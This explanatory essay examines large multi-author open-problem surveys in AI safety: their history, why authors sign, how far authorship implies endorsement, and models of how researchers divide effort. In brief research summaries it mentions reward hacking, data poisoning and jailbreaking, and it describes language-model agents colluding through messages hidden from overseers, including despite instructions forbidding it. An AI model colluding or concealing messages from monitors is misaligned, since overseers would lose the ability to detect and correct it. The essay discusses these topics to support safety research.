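# Many-author open-problem surveys in AI safety: why they are written, who uses them and what they leave out

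## What a many-author open-problem survey is

A many-author open-problem survey is a paper in which a large group of researchers from several organisations lists questions that their field regards as unsolved and worth solving, and explains each one for people who might work on it. In AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, such papers have appeared regularly since 2023, typically with thirty or forty authors from universities, research institutes and AI companies.

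A many-author open-problem survey, or problem survey for short, differs from other papers in three ways. It has many authors, who work for different employers. It mainly describes open problems, whereas an ordinary research paper reports results. It is also meant to get people outside the author group to work on those problems, though there is little direct evidence on whether they do.

### Neighbouring kinds of document

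Two 2023 papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) show what it means for problems to be a paper's main content. RLHF is a method for shaping how a language model behaves. People compare or rate the model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) is a conventional literature survey that takes up open questions in its closing discussion. It mentions in one sentence there a finding by Tien and colleagues that current methods often learn correlations in human feedback and miss its causes. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) uses the same finding to support one of 23 separately headed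 problems, and those problems fill the longest part of its argument.

One of the 23 problems is about the form of the feedback. A comparison shows which of two answers a person prefers, but not by how much. In an example from Casper and colleagues, evaluators always judge actions of type A to be worth 1. They judge actions of type B to be worth 10 on 40% of examples, and on the other 60% they overlook the value and judge it to be 0. A therefore wins 60% of comparisons, and a reward model that learns from comparisons will rank A higher, although B's average score is 4. Numerical scores would include the missing information, but people give them inconsistently and find them harder to produce. The entry also describes drawbacks of other kinds of feedback, but it doesn't propose a solution.

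A systematic review gathers studies under a stated search rule and reports what they jointly found, so its value depends on how complete it is. Problem surveys don't claim to be complete. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) describes its catalogue as incomplete and contrasts it with work such as a review by Shelby and colleagues, which sorted the harms described in 172 papers into five categories. The most recent survey, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), is closer to a systematic review because it used a structured literature search for each stage of risk management, but it too presents its list as illustrative.

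A research agenda states what one person, group or organisation intends or recommends to study. A company's agenda mainly describes how the company plans to use its own staff, whereas a problem survey lists problems for anyone to work on. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) contrast their list with the public agendas of leading AI companies, which they fault for concentrating on the directions that each company champions. They have an obvious interest in that comparison, and they call their own paper an agenda too.

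People who sign an open letter, such as the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, endorse all of its short text. A problem survey's authors often do not endorse everything in it, and several surveys include a note to that effect. Government-backed assessments have a different purpose. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, summarises the evidence on AI risks for policymakers and covers unsolved research questions where they limit the findings. The Singapore Consensus of 2025, a list of research priorities from an international conference, has traits of both surveys and assessments.

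### From six authors to forty

Open-problem surveys in AI safety began as short lists by small teams. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes five problems about accidents, meaning unintended harm that results from poor design. Two of them arise when a designer gives the system the wrong objective. The system may cause damage that the objective doesn't penalize (negative side effects), or it may score well in a way that defeats the designer's purpose (reward hacking). A third, scalable oversight, arises when checking the system's behaviour takes too many resources to do often. The other two arise from the learning process. A system may do something disastrous while exploring, or it may meet conditions unlike those it trained on.

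A fictional office-cleaning robot illustrates all five problems, and each comes with proposed experiments. For side effects, Amodei and colleagues consider penalising the robot according to how far its surroundings are from their starting state, but they point out that the robot would then also resist changes that other people make. A better version compares the future under the robot's actions with the future in which it does nothing, though "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) still treats the list as a commonly cited taxonomy, and compares three of its problems with real cases.

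*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) kept the small format but covered a wider range of machine learning (ML) safety problems. It has four areas: robustness (withstanding rare or hostile conditions), monitoring (detecting hazards and misuse), alignment (building models that pursue human values, which are hard to specify) and systemic safety (reducing wider hazards around deployed systems, such as cyberattacks). Topics in the paper have passages headed "Motivation" and "Directions", a layout that later surveys follow in substance. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt worked on both early lists.

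The author lists then grew about fivefold. Casper and colleagues covered a single training method. Anwar and colleagues covered the safety of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, from the theory of how they learn to their effects on employment. Reuel and colleagues covered technical AI governance, the technical analysis and tools that help people govern AI, such as ways to verify where a chip is located. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, covered attempts to explain what a neural network does by the mechanisms inside it. In April 2026 Ziosi and colleagues covered frontier AI risk management, the procedures by which organisations identify, assess and reduce the risks of general-purpose AI systems. They name as precedents David Hilbert's 1900 list of mathematical problems and four AI papers from 2025, including those of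 Reuel and Sharkey, so the problem survey was evidently a recognised form by then.

The figures below come from the papers' title pages, contents and headings. Each university counts as one organisation, even if several of its institutes appear, and unaffiliated authors do not add to the organisation count. The convener is the person or body that starts a survey, recruits its authors and controls the draft. Only the interpretability survey explicitly names a convener, so the other rows give the lead authors.

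| Survey | Date | Authors | Organisations | Convener or lead authors | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | June 2016 | 6 | 4 | Amodei and Olah (Google Brain) | 5 problems |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | September 2021 | 4 | 3 | Hendrycks (UC Berkeley) | 4 problem areas |
| Casper and colleagues | July 2023 | 32 | 14 | Casper (MIT) and Davies (Harvard) | 23 problems |
| Anwar and colleagues | 2024 | 42 | 23 | Anwar (Cambridge) | 18 challenges with 214 questions |
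| Reuel and colleagues | 2024 | 33 | 21 | Reuel (Stanford) and Bucknall (Centre for the Governance of AI) | 38 problem areas |
| Sharkey and colleagues | 2025 | 29 | 19 | Apollo Research, for Schmidt Sciences | 13 sub-sections in three groups |
| Ziosi and colleagues | April 2026 | not counted | 15 | Ziosi (Oxford) | 14 sub-sections in five stages |

The threshold for "many" authors is a convention, but its exact value hardly matters because no paper with a full author count falls between 6 and 29. Adding up the author counts would overstate the number of people involved, because Stephen Casper is an author of all five large surveys and seven of the RLHF survey's 32 authors are also among the language-model survey's 42.

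The last column is not directly comparable across surveys, because an entry in the RLHF survey describes something that goes wrong, while the smallest unit in the language-model survey is a research question. Casper and colleagues also divide their 23 entries into 13 tractable problems and 10 fundamental ones, where "fundamental" means that a full solution would no longer be a form of RLHF. They admit that the distinction is not sharp, and in places it does not hold. For example, they class as fundamental the problem that one reward function cannot represent a diverse society, but explain in an appendix that this is a limitation of AI alignment in general.

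A long list of open problems does not mean that a field is in trouble. Ziosi and colleagues warn that areas where they found few open problems may be too poorly understood for anyone to state the problems clearly. They also use "problem" more broadly than the earlier lists did, including not only gaps in scientific knowledge but also conflicts with established risk management frameworks and failures to carry out practices on which experts already agree. Unlike a question about scaling, which a theorem or an experiment could settle, some of their entries are difficulties that organisations will always have to manage.

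### One entry taken apart

The language-model survey has the most regular structure, and its challenge "Multi-Agent Safety Is Not Assured by Single-Agent Safety" is typical. An agent here is a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions, often with software tools. Anwar and colleagues call a challenge foundational if it would be very difficult to assure safety without overcoming it.

The entry opens with its motivation, which comes from game theory. A choice that is best for one agent considered alone can leave every agent worse off once others are choosing too, as in an arms race or the exhaustion of a shared resource. It follows that testing agents one at a time cannot show that a group of them is safe. Five sub-problems come next:

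- **Training.** Language models learn mostly from text and have little experience of dealing with other agents. Researchers do not know which dispositions, such as altruism or spite, they bring to such dealings, or how well they negotiate.
- **Correlated failures.** Many deployed agents share the same underlying model and may therefore fail in the same way. Attacks that break one model's safeguards already often work on others.
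- **Emergent behaviour.** A group may manage something that no member can do alone, which makes its behaviour hard to predict from tests of the members.
- **Collusion.** Agents may cooperate against the interests of outsiders, possibly through messages hidden in innocent-looking text. Motwani and colleagues found that such hidden collusion can arise even where the agents' instructions forbid it.
- **Transfer of older research.** Earlier work on multi-agent learning offers remedies such as contracts and reputation systems. It assumed small agents with explicit objectives, and language models are very large and have no explicit objective.

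The entry ends with nine research questions, numbered 54 to 62 in the survey. The companion website, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, lists each question's sub-section beside it. Three questions are about collusion, two are about training, two are about correlated failures, and there is one for each of the other sub-problems.

A question is usable if a researcher can tell from it where to start and what would count as an answer. Question 59, a request for benchmarks and adversarial evaluations of collusion between agents, meets both conditions. In the survey, it cites the study by Motwani and colleagues as the work to extend. According to the sub-section behind it, the tests should also put agents under pressure to collude. A doctoral student could begin with that study, build the test, and report which models collude and under what conditions.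 The website's version is less useful because it omits the reference to the study.

Question 61, on the same topic, is vague: "How can we train LLM-agents to avoid colluding behavior?" It names no method and no measure of success. It also leaves open what the training should suppress, since Anwar and colleagues say that cooperation between agents is often desirable and becomes collusion only when it undermines healthy competition or harms others. They also think that language models may eventually hide messages beyond detection, in which case a researcher could not tell whether an agent had stopped colluding or had learned to conceal it. Question 61 therefore depends on progress with question 59, but the list presents the two as equals without noting the dependence. The sub-section is again more concrete than the question. It suggests paraphrasing the agents' messages to disrupt hidden content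 and restricting their access to cryptographic services, neither of which appears in the list of questions.

Some of the vagueness is deliberate. Anwar and colleagues describe their questions as fairly open-ended and want each to be about the size of a graduate thesis, which should leave the student room to choose a method. Narrow questions also become outdated sooner. Question 55 asks for versions of two existing tests, Melting Pot (a suite of multi-agent games) and Hanabi (a cooperative card game), that suit language-model agents. A newcomer can start on this immediately, but the question becomes obsolete once somebody builds those versions or researchers move on to other tests. Question 61 will stay open longer, partly because it is so hard to say what would count as an answer.

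## What the documents say about their authors and readers

Anwar and colleagues say in a reader's guide at the front of their language-model survey that the survey's main purpose is to help junior researchers, and researchers new to the subject, find promising directions to work on. They assume only what a first-year graduate student in machine learning or language processing would know. Because the main text runs to about 100 pages, they made each of the 18 challenges self-contained and advise readers to pick the ones that interest them.

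They also welcome readers with no particular interest in safety, since many of the challenges are scientific puzzles about language models in their own right. The part on social and economic problems requires only a general familiarity with language models, and its introduction matches the problems to other disciplines that could help.

One reason for courting students is that, after the success of large language models, many academics came to feel that research of any consequence needed resources only companies had. Anwar and colleagues say they wrote their survey partly to rebut this view, and they argue that academics can contribute a great deal to safety and alignment. The survey is partly an attempt to recruit people who have the right training but doubt they can still do important work. Anwar and colleagues also ask other groups to compile similar lists for systems the survey leaves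 out, such as image generators, recommender systems and models used in biology.

Reuel and colleagues name technical researchers and research funders as their readers, and they had to begin by telling both that the subject existed. They searched Google Scholar and SSRN, a repository used mainly by social scientists, for papers on technical AI governance and found no matching title or abstract. This shows that the label was new, though people were already doing the work, and the survey cites a good deal of it. A cryptographer could easily have had skills that AI governance needed without having come across the term.

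The survey's reader guide includes a table that matches seven professional backgrounds to parts of the survey. It lists 24 sub-sections for machine learning theorists, 17 for cryptographers, 11 for hardware engineers and only four for mathematicians or statisticians. Many sub-sections are listed under several backgrounds. For example, verifying where a chip is located appears under both cryptography and hardware engineering.

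Reuel and colleagues appended a two-page brief for policymakers, which makes four recommendations. They want governments and funding bodies to pay for technical AI governance research, partly through open calls. They want policymakers to work with technical experts when setting objectives, and government bodies such as AI safety institutes to do their own research beyond testing models. They also ask international forums such as the G7 and the AI summits to give the topic more attention.

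In the brief, Reuel and colleagues ask for research funding, but in the main text they decline to judge whether the governance proposals behind their problems are desirable or would work. These positions are compatible, because research can show whether a proposal works. Still, the money would go to their own field, so a funder should read the brief as a request from an interested party. A funder also needs to know which of the 38 problem areas to fund first. The reader table doesn't help with this because it sorts the areas by expertise. The brief highlights evaluations, hardware mechanisms, research infrastructure and the monitoring of AI trends, but the request is for the field as a whole.

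Sharkey and colleagues are less explicit about their readers. They say they want to discuss which directions mechanistic interpretability would benefit most from prioritising, which suggests they wrote mainly for people already in the field. Two other lists are meant for very different readers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) offers 18 priority areas to governments, researchers, companies and individuals who may not know where their efforts would matter most. *Math for AI safety* (2026) invites only mathematicians. It advises them to choose a problem in familiar mathematical language and reduce it to the simplest interesting case, and it names mentoring programmes for newcomers and organisations that fund such work.

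### Krueger and Anwar's forum post

The language-model survey's first and last authors, Usman Anwar and David Krueger, gave a more personal account of its aims in a 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers. They describe the reader they had in mind as a first-year PhD student who is new to the safety of language models. Anwar, who conceived and led the project and did a large part of the research, writing and editing, was himself a second-year PhD student at the time, supervised by Krueger.

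The post also gives an aim that the survey's reader's guide doesn't mention, which is to spread researchers across more topics. Krueger and Anwar think that safety researchers, especially junior ones, cluster around a few topics, such as mechanistic interpretability, scalable oversight and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). They consider this a poor way to divide the work, because nobody knows in advance which line of research will succeed. They hoped the survey would make neglected problems easier to start working on.

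Krueger and Anwar name several such problems. One is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in a model's training data so that the model later misbehaves. They consider it as alarming as jailbreaking but say that far fewer people study it. Another is removing harmful capabilities that nobody has yet identified, which is harder than removing known ones. They also mention methods for tracing a model's behaviour back to particular training data, and the question of how much performance developers must give up to make a system safer.

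The survey serves this aim only in part. Anwar and colleagues give interpretability 11 sub-sections and data poisoning six, although Krueger and Anwar call interpretability crowded. This can reasonably be defended, since the interpretability sub-sections are largely about the weaknesses of existing methods and, according to the post, include directions that Alignment Forum readers have neglected. But a survey that claims to be comprehensive can hardly leave out popular topics, so a student who opens it at random is at least as likely to land on one of those as on a neglected one.

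Krueger and Anwar also wanted this forum's readers to pay more attention to mainstream machine learning research, where, in Krueger's experience, people are more sceptical about interpretability. The post calls the forum's optimism about interpretability unwarranted. It also says that both the forum's community and policymakers are far too optimistic about evaluations, the tests that developers and others use to judge what a model can do. These opinions are good evidence of what the two men hoped to change, but a note at the start says that the post may not reflect the views of the survey's other 40 authors.

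A commenter under the post objected to the phrase "safety/performance trade-offs", which is close to the title of one of the 18 challenges, because it suggests that developers already know how to make a system safe if they accept worse performance. The commenter was worried about people who work on governance rather than researchers, who can read the qualifications in the text. Most people who work on governance will never open the paper, and they may see little of the survey beyond its headings.

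### Why dozens of people sign

The lead authors explain fairly well why they wanted help. It is harder to establish why the helpers agreed to become authors, and for most of them the only evidence is indirect, such as roles, acknowledgements and overlaps between author lists.

The best documented motive for having many authors is coverage, since no small team knows enough to write about chip design, cryptography and model auditing. Reuel and colleagues describe in an appendix how they used their co-authors to fill the gaps. They began with a literature search and a draft list of "capacities", the things people must be able to do to govern AI, such as verifying a developer's claims. A focus group of five experts then looked for faults in the draft, and their feedback led the team to add a second dimension, which sorts problems by whether they concern data, computing hardware, models or deployment.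 The team then held interviews and further focus groups with co-authors and outside experts, more than 30 people in all, to discuss whether the categories were distinct and whether any open problem was missing. Each time the team added a capacity, they searched the literature on it and went back to the experts.

In *Megapapers and How to Write Them*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage uses "megapaper" for a work with unusual breadth and depth and a wide range of contributors. His examples include both the language-model survey and the governance survey, and he puts the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change near the far end of the same scale. His definition combines breadth of subject with breadth of contributors, which fits Reuel and colleagues' account.

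Coverage doesn't fully explain why a paper would have forty names on its title page, because a lead author can get criticism from specialists and thank them in the acknowledgements instead. Anwar and colleagues thank 29 people by name for discussions or feedback, and say that there were many more. The 29 include Ben Bucknall and Bilal Chughtai, who had leading roles in the governance and interpretability surveys.

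Seeking legitimacy is probably one reason for writing these surveys, and the documents partly support this. Anwar and colleagues present their varied academic author list as an advantage over the research agendas of AI companies. None of the 23 organisations they belong to is a company that builds the most capable models. In the governance section, they complain that academics disagree too much about AI risks to "speak with one voice" to policymakers, who therefore lack clear guidance to counter corporate influence. They don't say that the survey was meant to supply that voice, but a list with 42 academic names is an obvious step in that direction. *AI Security Priorities* makes a similar appeal by describing its priorities as "expert-vetted".

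This evidence concerns the people who assembled the lists. Whether any individual signed to lend a list weight can only be inferred. That motive is most plausible for senior researchers on projects led by students. The language-model survey, which Anwar led as a doctoral student, lists Yoshua Bengio as an adviser. Anka Reuel held a graduate fellowship at Stanford when she co-led the governance survey. A policymaker who has not heard of Anwar or Reuel may well have heard of Bengio.

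Anwar and colleagues write that most knowledge of how to develop language models responsibly is held inside AI companies. Recruiting from universities and institutes gave them credibility as outsiders, but presumably also left them without some of that knowledge. Sharkey and colleagues did include company researchers. Five of their 29 authors give Anthropic or Google DeepMind as their affiliation, although one of the five did the work before joining Anthropic.

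Lead authors care about credit. Reuel and Bucknall contributed equally and put their names in random order. They also ask others to cite the paper as "Reuel, Bucknall, et al.", so that the second name isn't lost in the "et al." In their post, Krueger and Anwar make a point of giving Anwar the main credit. For authors further down the list, the motive is inferred, but they do benefit. The language-model survey appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a peer-reviewed journal, so each of its 42 authors can list it as a publication. A widely read survey may well bring a co-author more citations than a narrow paper that took longer to write.

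A fourth possible motive applies only to people who work at AI companies, which have more safety problems than their own staff can study and may want outsiders to take some on. Anthropic has said so on its Alignment Science blog. Researchers often asked what work developers would find useful, so the company asked members of its alignment team to describe open problems they thought important, and published the results. It stresses that the list is neither comprehensive nor a statement of what the company is working on, although the company does study some of the topics.

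This shows that at least one laboratory wants outside help, but the list is the company's own and doesn't show why Anthropic's researchers joined the interpretability survey, which says that its views are not necessarily those of the authors' employers. The wish for outside help also can't explain the language-model survey, since no such laboratory took part in it.

The last candidate is access to a network, and the same people do turn up repeatedly. Five people are authors on both the language-model survey and the governance survey: Bengio, Stephen Casper, Lewis Hammond, Alan Chan and Markus Anderljung. Casper and Bengio appear again on *Open technical problems in open-weight AI model risk management*, a later survey about models whose trained parameters anyone can download. Contributors to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) include Chan, Bucknall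 and Lisa Soder from the governance survey and Dan Hendrycks from the survey on downloadable models.

Casper, an author of all the large surveys, is the clearest case. *Stephen Casper* (2025), a profile published in April 2025 by the organisers of the Singapore conference, describes him as a PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a resident researcher at the UK government's AI safety institute. He also led a research stream for MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, and had been a writer on the International AI Safety Report.

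The overlap could arise because signing a survey brings professional opportunities, or just as plausibly because conveners tend to invite people who are already well connected. It could also arise if only a few dozen people know enough about these subjects to be worth asking. To distinguish these explanations, someone would have to find out who was invited, who declined, and what happened to both groups afterwards.

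### What a signature commits an author to

The people listed as authors on a problem survey can have done very different amounts of work. On the title page of the language-model survey, Anwar and colleagues mark 14 authors as major contributors and 16 as advisers. Anwar is first author, and the other 11 have no mark. Advisers are therefore the largest group, and they include Krueger, who supervised the lead author. The marks don't show what an adviser did, which could have been anything from months of supervision to comments on a single section.

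Neither the title page nor the acknowledgements includes a statement of how far the authors endorse the whole text. By academic convention, the lack of such a statement implies that every author answers for the entire paper. The paper has 42 authors and covers subjects from data poisoning to the labour market, so it is hard to believe that each of them checked all of it. Krueger and Anwar evidently did not assume that their co-authors agreed with them on everything, since they added the note to their post.

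Anwar and colleagues chose challenges that they considered relatively undisputed and left out speculative ones, so most of the 42 authors probably accept that most of the 18 challenges are real problems. There is no comparable reason to think that they agree on which of the 214 questions matter most, or on how the field should divide its effort. They promise to give a platform to diverse research directions, which is a different goal from settling on a few.

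Reuel and colleagues are more precise, stating that, given the paper's scope, being an author does not entail endorsing all of it, except for the two lead authors. The other 31 may agree with nearly everything or with little beyond the part they worked on, and an outsider cannot tell which. This matters most for the policy brief. Under the endorsement statement, only Reuel and Bucknall are certain to support its request for research funding, but a reader could easily take it as the joint demand of 33 experts from 21 organisations.

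It is more reasonable to call the classification of problems a consensus, because more than 30 people helped revise it. But Reuel and colleagues describe it as expert-defined and shaped by the perspectives of the people involved, and they note that there is no ground truth to test it against. They compared it with earlier classifications of AI risks and governance problems and concluded that it had a place for every major challenge with a technical side. That comparison is a useful check for omissions, but experts also wrote the earlier classifications and could have missed the same problems.

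The interpretability survey has the weakest statement of the three. Sharkey and colleagues describe the text as a synthesis of the authors' views, prepared by Apollo Research on behalf of its sponsor, Schmidt Sciences. They add that the perspectives in it do not necessarily reflect the views of any individual author or institution, which, taken literally, means the survey might contain claims that none of its 29 authors believes.

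According to the note on author contributions, all the authors helped to write and edit various sections and commented on drafts. Lee Sharkey managed the project, did much of the writing, and reconciled the contributors' perspectives where necessary. The people who first drafted a passage may therefore not have decided its final wording.

The results are visible in the part on social and philosophical problems. Interpretability researchers disagree about whether to pursue understanding for its own sake or to judge their methods by practical results. Sharkey and colleagues set out the case for practical tests and report the complaint that interpretability work often omits comparisons with simpler methods. They add that a method can be worth developing even if it doesn't yet beat those alternatives. They conclude that progress will probably be fastest if the field pursues scientific and engineering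 goals at the same time. Both camps could accept this conclusion, but it gives little guidance to a researcher who has time for only one of these goals.

The same part contains a warning that corporations publish selectively and often have financial conflicts of interest, and that interpretability could end up serving corporate interests at the expense of safety. Authors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the paper. The disclaimer may have made that possible, since it lets an employee contribute to a critical text without speaking for the company or even for themselves. If so, the weak endorsement helped preserve the warning, which might have been cut if every author and employer had needed to approve the text.

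The disclaimers don't get stronger as the number of authors rises. The survey with the most authors has no disclaimer in the usual places, and the one with the fewest has the broadest. Three cases are too few to establish why, but an outside sponsor and authors with corporate employers are plausible reasons. Anyone who wants to cite a survey as expert opinion needs to check its disclaimer, because the number of authors is a poor substitute.

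The statements of purpose need similar caution. They are reliable evidence of whom the lead authors hoped to reach, but they don't show whether those people read the surveys or changed their plans. Krueger and Anwar hoped to spread researchers across more topics, which is specific enough to test by comparing what new researchers worked on before and after 2024. The test would have to separate the survey's influence from that of new models, new funding and advice from supervisors. A rise in papers on data poisoning, for instance, would prove little by itself, because a striking attack could just as easily have drawn people to the topic.

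## How a public list could change which problems people choose

A doctoral student who wants to study data poisoning has to find out what others have tried, decide what would count as progress, and hope that future employers will care about the result. A well-written description of an open problem helps with all three. It defines the task clearly enough that anyone who understands it could recognise a solution. It explains why a solution would be valuable and why existing methods haven't produced one, and points to work that a newcomer can build on. Once many people know that a problem is important and hard, they will also think well of whoever solves it.

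How much credit researchers get for solving a problem depends on how well known it is as well as how important it is. A problem can be important for years without helping anyone's career if only a few specialists know about it. A survey with forty well-connected authors can plausibly change this, because a student who answers one of its questions can cite the survey as evidence that the question mattered. But problems that are easy to explain get more publicity, and they are not always the most valuable.

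The argument so far assumes that specialists would agree on what counts as a solution, but in parts of AI safety they would not. Interpretability researchers, for example, disagree about whether to judge a result by the understanding it gives or by its practical use. A list can still give researchers in such a field context and starting points, but they will get credit for publishing on a listed topic whether or not they bring the field closer to an answer. Conveners can replace a vague question with a benchmark so that everyone measures success the same way, but researchers may then improve their scores without solving the original problem.

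In Thomas Kuhn's account of science, a field gets its shared methods from an achievement that others can build on. Stating a problem well makes such an achievement easier to recognise, but somebody still has to produce it.

### How researchers divide themselves between projects

Even if every listed problem is well stated, too many people may choose the same one. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) illustrates this with chemists who can look for a molecule's structure either by X-ray crystallography or by guessing and building models. They all agree that crystallography gives an individual the better chance, so they all choose it, and if it fails, no one has been trying the other method.

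Kitcher describes each method by a return function, which gives the chance that the method will succeed if n people use it. One version is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the highest chance the method can reach and k sets how quickly the chance approaches p as people are added. Each new person adds less than the one before. Suppose 20 chemists can use crystallography, with p = 0.6, or model-building, with p = 0.3, and k is 0.1 for both. Suppose also, as Kitcher does, that at most one method can succeed. If all 20 use crystallography, the community's chance of success is 0.52. The best division, with 13 on crystallography and 7 on model-building, raises it to 0.59.

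Kitcher then supposes that the chemists care only about a prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. Each chemist's own chance is the method's chance divided by the number of people using it, so some have a reason to leave the crowded method. With the numbers above, they stop switching when 18 use one method and 2 use the other, which gives the community a 0.56 chance of success. This recovers about half of what the community lost by crowding. Kitcher shows that prize-seekers can come much closer to the best division when added effort quickly raises a method's chance of success and the two methods are almost equally promising.

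Michael Strevens applied this reasoning to the priority rule, the convention that whoever makes a discovery first gets the credit. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) argues that the rule distributes researchers especially well when a second success would add little to the first. His later paper, *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), examines how the rule can fail. By herding he means that one research programme ends up with many more people than the best division of researchers would give it.

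These results require researchers to know what everyone else is working on and to agree about each project's prospects, as Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) point out in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*. They tested both assumptions in computer simulations of 500 researchers who chose between two projects. The projects had the same payoff and the same maximum chance of success, but one needed more people to reach that chance.

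With full information, most of the simulated researchers chose the harder project, as they should have. Muldoon and Weisberg then reduced how far each researcher could see, from a radius of about 24 units, which covered everybody, to 1. At 12 units most researchers worked on the easier project, and below 7 units nobody worked on the harder one. The researchers counted only the colleagues they could see, so they thought the easier project was short of people and overestimated how much they would add to it. Muldoon and Weisberg argue that real researchers would have trouble estimating the unseen part of their field, because people mostly know colleagues with similar interests and rarely know how large the field is.

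Disagreement about difficulty had a smaller effect. It put between 1% and 7% of the 500 researchers on the wrong project, or nearly 12% when the projects differed more in difficulty. Too many researchers always chose the easier project. But in a community of 50, about 17% wrongly chose the harder one, so a small specialty does not always crowd onto easy problems.

A survey can reduce disagreement by explaining how hard each problem is, but it doesn't show readers what other readers have decided to work on. If 200 students learn from the same survey that a topic is neglected, and none of them can see the others' plans, they may all move to it, and the topic would then no longer be neglected.

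### What extra credit does

*Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) contains the model that most closely resembles the publication of a list. The model begins when everyone learns that a problem exists and is important. Each scientist then decides whether to join the race to solve it or continue with ordinary work.

In an example from Bergstrom and colleagues, three scholars consider deciphering newly discovered Palaeolithic symbols. Alice has 10 units of scientific capital (skill, money, staff and contacts), Bob has 5 and Carol has 4. A solution is worth 20 to whoever finds it first, and each entrant's chance of being first is proportional to their capital. The entrants together give up other work worth 5, and each spends a fixed 4 on learning the techniques and equipping a team. If Alice and Bob enter, Bob can expect to gain 1, but Carol would lose about 0.8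 by joining them. If Alice and Carol enter, Bob would lose by joining. Both outcomes are stable, so who enters depends partly on whom the others expect to enter. They consider Alice and Bob the likelier pair because Carol would lose more than Bob from a mistaken entry.

A survey that explains the background should lower the fixed cost. If the cost falls from 4 to 3, Carol can expect a small gain even when competing with both Alice and Bob, so all three enter. The expected time to a solution falls by about a fifth. However, the three scholars' combined gain is only 6, whereas Alice and Bob alone would have gained 9 at the same lower cost. Whether it is worthwhile for Carol to enter depends on how urgently society needs the answer. An AI safety problem could be quite urgent, but the model doesn't include a figure for urgency.

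Bergstrom and colleagues also model what happens when researchers can publish partial results. Some researchers then leave after the easy stages, although they would have stayed to the end if only a full solution were publishable. This can delay the solution. A survey that divides a challenge into many separately publishable questions could have the same drawback.

Extra credit may also change how much risk people take. *How competition propels scientific risk-taking* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2025) models researchers who choose between safe projects and risky ones that are more valuable if they succeed. An elite journal has room for a quarter of the researchers' studies, and any other successful study can appear in an ordinary journal. When the elite journal offers twice the ordinary reward, half the researchers aim for it and choose projects with a 50% chance of success. When it offers three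 times the ordinary reward, three quarters aim for it and choose projects with a one in three chance. The share of all projects that succeed falls from 75% to 50%, though the successful risky ones are more valuable. If a survey makes its topics more prestigious, it may similarly attract people to them and encourage those people to take more risk.

Established researchers can decline such a contest, but those who still need a faculty job cannot. Gross and Bergstrom therefore expect people at different career stages to disagree about how much risk to accept. Competition for jobs also gives junior researchers a reason to take risks, which complicates the complaint that they cluster around a few topics. They could do both by choosing risky projects within a popular topic.

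### Twenty researchers and two problems

A small calculation shows how the same list could help one field and harm another. Suppose that 20 researchers can each work on one of two equally valuable problems, and that each has an independent 0.1 chance of solving the problem they choose within some fixed period. If n people work on a problem, the chance that at least one solves it is 1 − 0.9^n, because 0.9^n is the chance that they all fail. Adding the chances for the two problems gives the expected number of problems solved. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with the first problem worth three times as much as the second.

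| Researchers on each problem | Expected solutions | Expected value if the first problem is worth 3 and the second 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 1.30 | 2.61 |
| 16 and 4 | 1.16 | 2.79 |
| 18 and 2 | 1.04 | 2.74 |
| 20 and 0 | 0.88 | 2.64 |

The effect of a public list depends on where people were already working. If 20 people are split evenly between two equally valuable problems, and each has an independent 10% chance of solving theirs, the expected number of problems solved is 1.30. A list that persuades six people to move from the second problem to the first lowers that number to 1.16. But if 18 people start on the first problem and two on the second, a list that persuades eight to move to the second raises the number from 1.04 to 1.30. Moving people helps in this case because the eighteenth person on a problem adds only 0.017 to the chance of a solution, while the third adds 0.081.

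The desire for credit should undo some of the damage. With 16 researchers on one problem and 4 on the other, a researcher on the crowded problem has about a 5% chance of getting the credit, and would have about an 8% chance after switching. If researchers could see this difference and move freely, they would return to an even split and the list's effect would be temporary, but Muldoon and Weisberg's simulations suggest that they often won't see it.

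This result depends heavily on the assumption that the two problems are equally valuable. If the first is worth three times as much as the second, moving from an even split to 16 and 4 is an improvement, and the best split is 15 and 5. Credit no longer leads researchers to the best split. If credit is proportional to a problem's value and everyone working on the problem has an equal chance of getting it, all 20 researchers will choose the more valuable problem, because even the twentieth expects more credit there than from working alone on the other. A list that attracted five people to the less valuable problem would then be useful, although its critics could truthfully say that it drew them away from more important work.

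Researchers' chances of success may not be independent if they work on the same problem with the same method. Suppose there is an even chance that the method can't work at all, and that if it can, each researcher has a 0.2 chance of success. Each person's overall chance is still 0.1, but ten people now solve their problem with probability 0.45, compared with 0.65 if their chances were independent. If five of them switch to a different method with the same prospects, and the two methods' chances are independent, the probability rises to 0.56 without anyone changing problems. So a survey might help by suggesting several approaches to one problem, even if it doesn't affect which problems people choose.

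It can also fail because researchers need one another. If each problem needed at least 12 people, a split of 10 and 10 would solve neither, while a split of 16 and 4 would give 0.81 expected solutions. Kitcher considers a similar case, in which a method achieves little until enough people use it. A large community can get stuck on the other method because no one gains by switching alone. His remedy is for a laboratory director to switch and take the graduate students along. A public list might have a similar effect by giving each reader reason to expect others to join them, and signatories who run research groups can move several people at once.

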